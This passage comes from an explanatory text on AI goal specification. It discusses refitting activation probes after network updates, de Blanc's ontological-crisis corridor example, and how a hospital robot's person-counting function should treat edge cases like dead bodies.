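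Probes are especially likely to need refitting, because they depend on particular activations. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on a position with a ring and on one that differed by a single stone. The activations differed clearly in a few parts of layer 26, and training against the attack changed the activations in those same parts. A probe that relied on them could give different answers for the same board after such an update. It would still return a number between 0 and 1, so the user would have no sign of the problem.

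The engineers should therefore keep the labelled camera images as well as the activations saved from the old network. They can then run the images through the new network, test the old probe on the new activations and refit it if its accuracy has fallen, without labelling the images again. Event probabilities also require new outcomes, so for a forecast of 1 per cent the engineers have to collect 1,000 encounters again, in a simulator if necessary.

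### When the agent's model of the world changes

An agent's goal can also lose its clear meaning when the agent's ontology changes, meaning its model of what exists and how those things behave. If the goal refers to things in the old model, the agent can't evaluate it in the new one without a translation. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this problem an ontological crisis.

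In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The proposed method searches for a translation from the new places to the old ones and another in the opposite direction. Each translation may assign probabilities to several places instead of picking one.

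With a good pair of translations, each model can reproduce the other's predictions. For instance, a program can translate a place in the new model into the old one, apply the old model's rule for moving left, and translate the result back. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The program adjusts both translations to minimize the total mismatch over all actions and everything the agent might see.

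The best result from ten attempts matched the ends of the two corridors almost perfectly, so the agent would still go to the right end. The middle of the five new places matched each of the two middle places in the old model with a probability of about one half. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four old places, the translated goal would have been worth 1 in the fourth new place and about 0.5 in the third. The designers might have wanted a different translation, but the formula includes no information about their intentions.

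de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also needs an explicit list of states, which a neural network doesn't provide. Refitting a probe to labelled images is a practical substitute, because the images stay the same when the network's way of representing people changes. But it works only for the kinds of case that the labels cover.

### Who counts as a person

Even when everybody agrees on the facts, whether to count someone can depend on the purpose of the count. Suppose the robot passes a stretcher carrying the body of a patient who has just died, or a screen on wheels through which a doctor outside the corridor is talking to a patient. A rule against collisions might reasonably count the body, since the robot should not hit it, but a condition on the number of people alive has to exclude it.

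An accuracy test can't settle whether the function should count a dead body as a person, because it compares the function's output with labels that already reflect someone's decision on that question. Suppose 20 of 10,000 test images show a dead body, and the function counts each body as a person and handles every other image correctly. Its accuracy is 100 per cent if the labels count bodies as people and 99.8 per cent if they don't. A larger test set would measure that difference more precisely but wouldn't show which labels to use.

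The hospital should therefore write down its rule for such cases before anyone labels the images, and test these cases as a separate group. Where people disagree, the function can return two counts, one with the disputed cases and one without. This takes more labelling, and somebody still has to decide which count each safety rule uses.
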